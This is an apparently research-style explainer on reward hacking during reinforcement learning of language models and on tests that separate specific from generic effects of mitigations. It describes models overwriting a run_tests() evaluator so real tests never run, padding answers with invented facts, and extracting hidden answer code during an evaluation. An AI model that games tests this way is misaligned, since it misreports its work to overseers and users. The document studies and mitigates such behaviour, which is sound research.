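# Specific mechanism or generic regularisation: how to tell why a training intervention reduces reward hacking

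## Reward hacking and the training changes meant to reduce it

Reward hacking means earning high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. AI companies use reinforcement learning to improve language models at coding, mathematics and other work, and a model sometimes finds an easier way to earn reward than doing the work. Researchers have proposed many changes to training that make this rarer, but it is often unclear why they help. A change may act on the hack itself, or it may make the model learn less of everything, and we can't tell which from the final hacking rate alone.

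Reward hacking affects current models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither number robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

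### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score the model trains on, and the true reward is the score that measures performance on the intended task. Developers train on a proxy because the true reward usually takes too many resources to compute for every answer or is too vaguely defined. For example, developers who want good code might reward code that passes a set of tests.

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions (a language model is one such rule). A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

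$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although the two rooms are worth twice as much to the owner. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom removes the conflict in this small case. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes all those that choose at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Language models choose their words at random, so a developer cannot expect to write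 a useful proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation.

That theorem is about whether a hack is possible, and training may not find it. In earlier experiments where training did find a hack, the proxy and the true reward often rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy it started from. The choice of definition can decide whether a run counts as hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter language model, to write short biographies under a reward that gave double weight to the number of facts. The model learned to pad its text with invented dates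 and places. Its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11, but the equally weighted total of the scores, which serves as the performance measure, rose from 0.96 to 1.46. If that total is taken as the true reward, this is not hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, though it plainly is when judged by what the model does to get its reward. That behavioural sense is the one that matters for most of the experiments on mitigation.

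### How training changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training program computes the loss

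$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model already gives high probability to each token of the answer. The program works out the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with further examples. No reward enters the calculation, so when researchers study hacking in supervised fine-tuning they usually put hacks into the example answers.

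Reinforcement learning has no fixed answers to imitate. The algorithm in most of the experiments on reward hacking in small open models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate how good a typical answer would be. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question. One training step goes as follows:

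1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt.
2. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward $R_i$.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the others in its group.
4. The program changes the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

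The advantage, in the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO also has two mechanisms that restrain how much the model changes. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in a single round of updates, and a KL penalty penalises drift from a reference model, normally the model before training.

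The formula has several consequences for reward hacking. If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. If a share $p$ of the answers gets one high reward and the rest get one low reward, the advantage of the high scorers is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because the standard deviation is small when rewards vary little, which makes the advantages large. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer containing both sensible code and a trick that fools the scorer scores well, both become more likely, and it takes many answers for training to separate the part that earned the reward from the part that didn't.

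### A coding environment with a loophole

A loophole is the flaw in a training environment that a hack exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built an environment around a loophole and released it openly. They wanted a small model to learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without instructions to cheat or earlier training on examples of cheating.

The tasks are medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Removing those that Qwen3-4B already solved in all 16 attempts left 992 for training. Each prompt mentions in passing that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model's own code can redefine that function. If an answer includes its own `run_tests()`, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. Trained models wrote versions that return immediately, print results without checking them,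 or check only the easy examples from the problem statement.

A solution earns 3.0 for passing the tests and another 0.5 for well-formed code. Each answer's category depends on whether the code passes the real tests, whether it defines `run_tests()`, and whether it passes its own version of that function. The table lists the categories and the training reward for each, assuming the code compiles.

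| Category | Passes the real tests | Defines `run_tests()` | Passes its own version | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | – | 3.5 |
| Correct, attempted hack | yes | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Reward hack | no | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | no | no | – | 0.5 |

A hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, so its advantage depends on how the other answers to the same problem score. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a hard problem, of which 15 are wrong and one is a hack. The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the hack's advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If eight of the other answers had been honest solutions, the hack and each honest solution would have had an advantage of only 0.88.

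Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. The program samples 256 answers per step, so at that rate an attempt appears about once every four steps. This was enough for hacks to outnumber correct answers in a training step after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every observed run without an intervention. After 200 steps, the models hacked in about 79% of their answers to the evaluation problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function, so about 93% of answers contained an attempt to replace the evaluator. The evaluation used other names for the function, such as `verify_answer`, which rules out that the models had merely memorised writing `run_tests`.

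The gap between 79% and 93% matters because an intervention could lower the count of strict hacks without making the model overwrite tests less often, for example if the model solved more problems correctly but still overwrote the tests. A study that reports only the strict rate would count this as mitigation.

The 2026 experiments extended the same environment to 400 steps and ten random seeds, and the model hacked the reward in all ten untreated runs. These untreated runs already included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, a cap on the size of the gradient, and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights frozen. Testing a stronger KL penalty in this set-up therefore means comparing it with a weaker penalty rather than with none.

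### The baseline without the loophole

Qwen3-4B models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time when later tested with it open. Ordinary reinforcement learning on LeetCode problems therefore does not teach a model to overwrite tests, and the 79% rate comes from training that rewarded overwriting them. The result also counts against the idea that the model misreads the prompt, since models trained without the loophole ought to misread it too.

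The loophole-free baseline also shows how much programming the model can learn from these problems when it cannot hack, and this is its more important use for judging interventions. Low hacking is easy to achieve, since the model already hacks little before training. An intervention that froze the weights would keep hacking that low but teach the model no programming. *Steering RL Training* therefore counts an intervention as successful only if hacking is no higher than in the baseline and performance is no lower. It measures performance on problems with the loophole closed, so that hacks cannot inflate the score. The aim is selectivity, meaning a large reduction in hacking relative to any reduction in the desired learning.

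The baseline is a good but imperfect standard for comparison. It is not an upper limit on performance, since some runs with a perfect hack detector outperformed it. Comparing final results with the baseline also doesn't show why a treatment works. If a treated model hacks less and solves somewhat fewer problems than the baseline, the treatment may have made hacking less attractive, or it may have kept the model at a stage of training before hacking starts.

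### Ways of intervening

Proposals for reducing reward hacking during training fall into a handful of families:

- Regularisers, such as the KL penalty, add a cost for moving away from the original model, whatever the direction of the movement.
- Limits on weight updates restrict how much training can change or which weights it can change, for instance through a lower learning rate, a low-rank adapter or a mask on the gradient.
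- Steering vectors add a direction to the model's internal activations during training, or remove one, where the direction stands for a trait such as sycophancy or hacking.
- Inoculation prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out at test time.
- Penalties and filters rely on a detector that flags suspected hacks, and either lower the reward of the flagged answers or exclude them from the update.

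In the LeetCode environment, penalties based on a perfect detector reduced hacking to about zero, while inoculation prompts gave modest and very uneven protection. These types of intervention differ in how much information about the hack they require. A KL penalty needs none, whereas a detector has to recognise the hack. This suggests that detectors, prompts and steering vectors may work through that information, while regularisers may work by limiting how much training changes the model overall.

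Hacking rates varied even among untreated runs, which is a reason for caution in crediting an intervention with a reduction. *Steering RL Training* reports one untreated run in which a few words were added to the prompt, explaining that `run_tests()` checks the test cases with assert statements and raises an error if any case fails. After training, that model hacked about 21% of the time, against 79% with the original wording. This was a single run, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The later study by Wong and colleagues offers firmer evidence because it used ten seeds per condition. With an easier set of problems, six of ten untreated runs hacked instead of all ten, and hacking began on average 70 steps later. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, Wong and colleagues extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps. The rates hardly changed, which is evidence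 against simple delay but does not establish how the easier problems affected hacking.

Hacking fell even though neither change contained a detector, a steering vector or any instruction about cheating, so the drop needs another explanation. If a steering vector had produced the same drop, its designers could easily have credited the direction they chose.

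## Four explanations for a fall in reward hacking

Suppose an untreated model ends up hacking in 79% of its answers, as in the LeetCode environment, and a model trained with a steering vector ends up at 10%. The drop has four possible explanations. The vector may have worked because of its direction. Any other vector of the same length might have worked equally well. The vector may have slowed training so much that the model never reached the stage at which hacking rises sharply. Or the model may have learned to hack only when the vector is present, and the developer removed it before the test.

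### Definitions and cases

A placebo control is a training run with an intervention of the same form and size but with its relevant content removed. The content of a steering vector is its direction, so a placebo is a random vector of equal length. The content of an inoculation prompt is its meaning, so a placebo is an unrelated prompt. A placebo detector flags as many answers as the real one but picks them at random. Let $H_0$ be the hacking rate after untreated training, $H_c$ the rate with the real intervention and $H_p$ the average rate with placebos. Then

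$$H_0 - H_c = (H_0 - H_p) + (H_p - H_c).$$

The first bracket is the part of the fall that any intervention of that form and size would produce, and the second is the part that depends on the intervention's content. If placebo runs in the example above ended at 50%, 29 of the 69 points would be generic and 40 would be due to the vector's direction. This split does not explain how either part came about.

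An intervention works by a specific mechanism to the extent that its effect depends on its content, and this dependence makes the second bracket large. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case in *Shifting the Gradient*, although it involves a persona and not a reward hack. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers in an "evil" voice, and its evil expression reached 91.7 out of 100. They then repeated the training with preventative steering, which adds a trait vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. A trait vector is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that don't. With this vector, evil expression reached only 33.3, while a random vector of the same length made almost no difference.

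The same experiments include a borderline case. At a higher strength, the evil vector also cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in models trained on sycophantic answers, while a sycophancy vector at that strength left evil expression at 81.4. The vector's direction matters here, but the name "evil" poorly describes what the vector does. A vector named "reward hacking" could have the same problem.

Generic regularisation is an effect that any constraint or perturbation of the same kind and size would have, so $H_p$ is about equal to $H_c$ and both are below $H_0$. A clear case is the gradient penalty of Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the usual objective $J$, the expected proxy reward, with

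$$J(\phi) - \gamma \,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in the formula describes a hack, so there is no content for a placebo to remove.

The penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* is harder to classify. It is a KL penalty and needs no description of the hack, which suggests generic regularisation, but it constrains the model's token probabilities only on the prompt, not on the answer. It kept hacking under 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. According to the paper, models learn to hack by changing how they represent the task while reading the prompt. If so, the choice of tokens is part of a specific mechanism, and the proper placebo would be an equally strong penalty on other tokens.

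Reduced effective learning means that the model has moved less far along the same path of training. If $T$ is task performance, there is an earlier step $s$ of the untreated run that matches the treated run at step $t$ on both measures:

$$H_c(t) \approx H_0(s) \quad\text{and}\quad T_c(t) \approx T_0(s), \quad s < t.$$

Stopping early is the clearest case. A developer who stopped the LeetCode run at step 60, before hacking became dominant, would have a model that rarely hacks but has learned only part of the programming.

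A lower learning rate is a borderline case, because it can change what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. When each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer, the three lowest learning rates reduced the share of wrong answers among accepted ones in all ten seeds. The two highest rates increased it in all ten, and accuracy also collapsed.

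Conditional learning means that the model learns a behaviour but shows it mainly when a cue from training is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tests for this by checking whether, after fine-tuning, the behaviour is substantially stronger with the cue than with a diverse set of prompts that lack it. *ContextLift* (2026) reports a clear case in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Mixing general safety examples into the training data cut the share of misaligned answers from between 34% and 38% to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but a single sentence mentioning the subject of the harmful data raised it again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

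Often there is no such switch. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour returned more strongly the closer a prompt moved the model's internal state to its state in training. This evidence is correlational, and most learned behaviour probably weakens somewhat outside the training context. The word "substantially" in the definition does not settle where ordinary weakening ends and conditional learning begins.

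### How the explanations combine

Several of these effects can occur in one training run. To compare defences fairly, Grant and colleagues also trained on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. The evil vector lowered evil expression from 91.9 to 37.5, and its direction mattered. But it also impaired wanted learning, reducing the share of capitals, a harmless trait, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Most of the remaining evil expression disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and evaluation, so part of what the model learned depended on the training context.

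In inoculation prompting, the prompt's content and its role as a cue are harder to separate. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that only prompts with an appropriate meaning worked, which points to a specific mechanism. It also suggests that inoculated models may show the trait only when a trigger is present, which is conditional learning. Both can be true if the prompt's meaning determines which behaviour the model ties to the cue. With an irrelevant prompt, the model would then tie all the behaviour it learned to the cue, including the behaviour the developer wants.

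A prompt's content can also reduce how much the model learns. If the prompt asks for exactly what the training examples contain, the model already gives those answers a high probability, so the loss has little room to fall. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that some supposed inoculation prompts may work this way. The same can happen in GRPO if a prompt makes every answer in a group a successful hack, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group. An unrelated prompt would not have this effect, so the intervention would beat its placebo even though it only reduced learning.

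### Content and selectivity

Whether the effect depends on the intervention's content and whether the effect is selective are separate questions. All four combinations of answers are possible, but researchers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

| | Selective | Not selective |
|---|---|---|
| Content matters | A penalty on answers that an accurate detector flags | A trait vector that blocks harmless habits almost as much as the trait; a prompt that already produces the rewarded answers |
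| Content does not matter | A gradient penalty, if hacks are fragile; a KL penalty, if hacks are far from the starting model | Any constraint strong enough to block most learning |

A correctly aimed direction can still damage wanted learning. In the experiment with capital letters, the evil vector removed 59% of the evil expression and 49% of the capitals, so it was barely selective. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reports a more selective result from teaching a model 1,000 new facts while steering against hallucination. Steering brought hallucination back to its level before training. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 79%, compared with 93% without steering, so the model learned about a sixth less.

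A generic regulariser can selectively remove hacks if they are fragile. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a hack is often a sharp peak in the reward. For example, a judge model may accept a wrong answer in one particular format but give no reward if the answer changes slightly, whereas a correct answer still earns reward after small changes. Penalising large gradients steers training away from sharp peaks, so it can remove the hack and keep the skill without any information about the loophole. The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among separate tokens, and it does not rule out flat hacks. Overwriting `run_tests()` may well be one, since models earned full reward with many different versions of the function.

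Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point can have a similar effect. If a model initially shows a behaviour with probability $p$, it must move by a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ to show it every time. This minimum is about 7.0 for a behaviour that begins in 0.09% of answers, the rate of attempted hacks in the LeetCode environment before training, and 2.3 for one that begins in 10% of answers. A KL penalty therefore discourages a rare hack more than an honest solution that the model already finds occasionally.

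This protection has a limit, which follows from a known result that Li and colleagues use as their baseline. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward. If a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their odds stay what they were before training. A stronger penalty makes both rarer in the same proportion. On a problem the model almost never solves honestly, the hack may be the nearest rewarded answer, and the penalty then favours it. Real training takes limited steps and need not reach this optimum, as the learning-rate results show.

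Reduced effective learning can also look selective, because hacking starts late in training. Stopping the LeetCode run at step 60 would prevent nearly all the hacking but keep some of the improvement in programming. Selectivity after a fixed number of steps is therefore weak evidence of a specific mechanism. A matched-progress comparison avoids this problem by comparing runs at equal task learning instead of equal steps.

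### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole effect. Explanations with the same letter in a row make the same prediction, so the test in that row cannot distinguish between them.

| Test | Specific mechanism | Generic regularisation | Reduced effective learning | Conditional learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo of equal size | Hacking returns to the untreated level | Hacking stays low (A) | Hacking stays low (A) | Hacking stays low (A) |
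| Longer training | Hacking stays low (B) | Hacking stays low (B) | Hacking rises to the untreated level | Hacking stays low without the cue (B) |
| Training without the loophole | Task learning is normal | Depends on the regulariser | Task performance is lower (C) | Task performance is lower without the cue (C) |
| Reversed sign | Hacking rises above the untreated level or starts earlier | Hacking stays low (D) | Hacking stays low (D) | Hacking stays low (D) |
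| Cue restored at test | Hacking stays low (E) | Hacking stays low (E) | Hacking stays low (E) | Hacking returns |

The placebo row follows from the definitions if two conditions hold. First, in the reduced-learning explanation, the slowdown must come from the intervention's size. A prompt that already produces the rewarded answers doesn't meet this condition. Second, the developer must remove the placebo before the test, as with the real intervention, because a random vector or an unrelated sentence can serve as a cue just as well.

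If an intervention only delays hacking, a treated run will catch up with an untreated one given longer training. Generic regularisation predicts that hacking will stay low only if the regulariser changes where training settles. Under Grant and colleagues' steering vector, evil expression levelled off early, but under inoculation prompts it rose gradually. Anthropic likewise reports that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened inoculation prompting. Such a rise fits delay but doesn't prove it, because a specific defence can also weaken, for example if the model's internal directions shift and an old vector no longer matches them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) checked for this shift in reinforcement learning with and without access to a hack. The three directions it tested barely moved, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those of the original model.

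Without a loophole, the model has no hack to learn, so the run shows the intervention's other effects. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* includes a comparable test in which the model was trained on correct medical answers. Steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, so a vector can reduce a trait that the data never taught. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. But MMLU doesn't measure how much the model learned from the medical data, so steering may still have reduced that learning.

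Reversing the sign is possible only for interventions that have one, such as a vector or a penalty. In preventative steering, adding the vector during training should lower the trait afterwards, and subtracting it should raise it. Steering during use should have the opposite effects. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered a model along a "task badness" direction while it worked on impossible tasks. Adding the direction raised cheating on one task from 41% to 75%, and to 87% at twice the strength. Subtracting it lowered cheating on another task from a baseline of 97%. These results show that the direction influences hacking, but not that adding it during training would protect a model. Steering strength also matters, because stronger steering began to impair the model, and an impaired model may hack less whatever the sign. In the LeetCode environment, untreated models already try to overwrite the tests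 in 93% of answers. That rate has little room to rise, so the onset of hacking would be a better measure there than the final rate.

Restoring the cue requires a control model that never trained on the loophole, because a request to hack or a hacking vector can produce hacks in that model too. Only hacking beyond what the same cue produces in the control counts as conditional learning. A KL penalty or a gradient penalty adds nothing to the model's input or activations, so there is no cue to restore.

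A placebo, longer training and a restored cue are together enough to tell the four explanations apart when only one applies. The placebo is needed to distinguish specific effects from generic ones. Longer training is needed to distinguish generic regularisation from reduced learning, and the restored cue to distinguish generic regularisation from conditional learning. Mixed causes will give intermediate results, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction.

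### Does the cause matter to a developer?

A developer might reply that all this testing is beside the point, with an argument like this:

1. The developer wants a model that does the intended task without hacking.
2. The hacking rate and the task performance on new problems show whether a model does so.
3. Two models with the same results on both measures are therefore equally good for the developer's purpose.
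4. Explaining why an intervention worked changes neither result.

The developer can then choose an intervention by its results and ignore the cause. *Steering RL Training* uses this standard, which is sensible for comparing interventions in one environment. Even reduced learning may be acceptable. If a model has learned enough before it starts hacking, stopping training at that point is a simple solution.

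The argument's weak point is its second premise. The measurements come from one model, one loophole, one length of training and one set of prompts, and the cause of the effect determines which of these the developer can change without losing the benefit. An effect that comes from delay will disappear with longer training, while one that comes from conditional learning may disappear when a user's message resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common treatments for emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with benign data, further training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each could appear to work in standard tests but leave misalignment that returned in response to contextual triggers. So two models with equal scores can differ in a way that matters to the developer, which undermines the third premise.

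A specific mechanism is not always safer against new loopholes, because an effect that depends on recognising one hack may not extend to another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties and filters removed most of the hacking that the detector could catch but left high rates of hacking that it could not. A gradient penalty might work against a loophole that nobody has found, provided the new hack is fragile too.

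The argument about larger models is mostly inference. If a larger model learns faster, a slowdown tuned on a small model may no longer prevent it from hacking. But evidence of a specific mechanism doesn't guarantee transfer either. On Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues' steering reduced a habit of talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5, but at the same strength it reduced hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5.

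A low hacking rate may also be too narrow an aim. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* argues that training which produces reward hacking is more likely to produce training-gaming, in which a model does what training rewards in order to serve some other goal. If so, an intervention that only ties hacking to a cue could leave training-gaming, the more serious problem, in place.

The developer could answer by testing longer runs, other loopholes, restored cues and bigger models. Knowing the cause adds little if an intervention passes all these tests, but each one requires another training run, and the next model may not exist yet. Knowing the mechanism can reduce the testing needed. Before any fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues measured how the training data would push the model's activations along each trait vector. From this they correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect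 against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The method had exceptions, including a hallucination vector that looked promising but barely worked. The argument from results alone is therefore sound for a finished model used under the conditions the developer tested, but much weaker for a method that other developers will apply to new models.

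## Regularisers that know nothing about the hack

A constraint on training can reduce hacking even if it contains no information about the loophole, because hacks are often rarer than honest solutions before training, or more fragile. KL and chi-squared penalties rely on hacks being rarer, and gradient regularisation relies on them being more fragile.

### What a KL penalty limits

With a KL penalty, training maximises the proxy reward minus $\beta$ times

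$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. It grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model found unlikely. The penalty therefore limits changes in behaviour and ignores any change to the weights that leaves behaviour alone.

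Because the divergence is averaged over the model's own answers, the penalty barely restrains a hack that is still uncommon, but restrains it much more once it starts to dominate those answers. In the LeetCode environment, raising the rate of attempted hacks from 0.09% to 1% adds only about 0.015 to the divergence, while attempting a hack every time adds at least 7.0.

### The chi-squared bound

A proxy usually looks sensible on ordinary behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed, which goes with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on this proxy learned to block a highway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. *Correlated Proxies* therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before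 training. The correlation may break down on other behaviour. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the remedy as staying "in distribution", and a theorem in *Correlated Proxies* shows how much true reward this guarantees.

The derivation is short for a model that writes a single answer. Standardise both rewards over the starting model's answers, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the standardised true reward $Z$ and the standardised proxy $\tilde Z$. The proxy splits into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $U$:

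$$\tilde Z = rZ + U.$$

Since $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ have correlation $r$, the remainder has mean 0, variance $1-r^2$ and no correlation with $Z$. Now average the equation over the trained model's answers. If $\tilde G$ and $G$ are the resulting gains in proxy and true reward, in standard deviations, then

$$\tilde G = rG + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

The last term is where hacking can enter, because training can raise the proxy by finding answers with a large remainder. But $U$ averages zero under the starting model, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this term can become:

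$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] = \sum_y \sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,U(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the two models. Rearranging gives the bound:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

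If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen.

A simplified version of the LeetCode environment illustrates the bound. Suppose the starting model solves 10% of problems honestly and hacks 0.09% of them. Both kinds of answer earn a proxy reward of 1, but only honest solutions earn a true reward of 1. Over the starting model's answers, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.995, so the proxy looks almost perfect. The two models to compare are one that always solves the problem honestly and one that always hacks, each keeping the starting model's relative probabilities among answers of its kind.

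| | Always honest | Always hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain $\tilde G$ | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 3.0 | 33.3 |
| Penalty $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ | 0.30 | 3.32 |
| Lower bound on true gain $G$ | 2.70 | −0.33 |
| Actual true gain $G$ | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The two models earn the same proxy reward, but the penalty is eleven times larger for the hack because the starting model hacks so rarely. The calculation uses no information about which answers are hacks.

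As with the KL penalty, this protection depends on honest solutions being more common than hacks at the start. If the starting model solved only 0.05% of the problems, the bound would be negative even for a model that always solved them honestly. *Correlated Proxies* also constructs cases in which a policy could improve both rewards but the bound is never positive. So the theorem can certify an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will find one. The developer also needs to know $r$, which requires measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the starting model's answers.

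A KL penalty has no such guarantee, and it discourages rare behaviour less strongly. If $d$ is the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence is the average of $d$ over the trained model's answers, whereas the chi-squared divergence is the average of $e^d - 1$. In the example above, KL penalises always hacking about three times as much as always solving the problem, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalises it eleven times as much.

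KL and chi-squared penalties performed similarly in the one language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, which used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94 (medians over five seeds). The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. Both results use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be hard to find without measuring the true reward.

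The choice of what to penalise matters more in tasks with many steps. One experiment trained a policy to give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient under a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A single slightly smaller dose hardly differs from the base policy's dose, but many of them can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on individual actions left the true reward at −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy's −72.6 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters, raised it to −47.6 thousand. Training on the true reward itself reached −43.4 thousand. The two kinds of penalty coincide for a model that writes one answer to one prompt, but differ for agents that take many actions.

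### Gradient regularisation and flat optima

A hack that is already common before training gets past a penalty on rarity. Gradient regularisation might still stop it, because it penalises the squared size of the gradient and not the distance from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that this keeps the proxy accurate:

1. The penalty steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly change the proxy reward.
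2. At a flat optimum, small changes to the answer rarely change the proxy reward by much either.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about some of them.

The third step has a precise form. Let $P$ be the probability that two of the model's answers are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward. Suppose that the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most $L\delta$, which is less than $K$. The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward predicts which of two answers people prefer, and the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

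$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Sharp peaks therefore imply an inaccurate proxy. Flat hacks remain possible, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even cause them, although they did not see this happen.

An exact calculation of the penalty's effect would need second derivatives, so the program approximates it with two ordinary gradients. It computes the gradient $g_1$ of the loss at the current weights, takes a tiny step $\varepsilon g_1$ that makes the loss worse, and computes the gradient $g_2$ there. The update then uses

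$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one set of mathematics runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little beside the 7.4 seconds that the model took to generate its answers.

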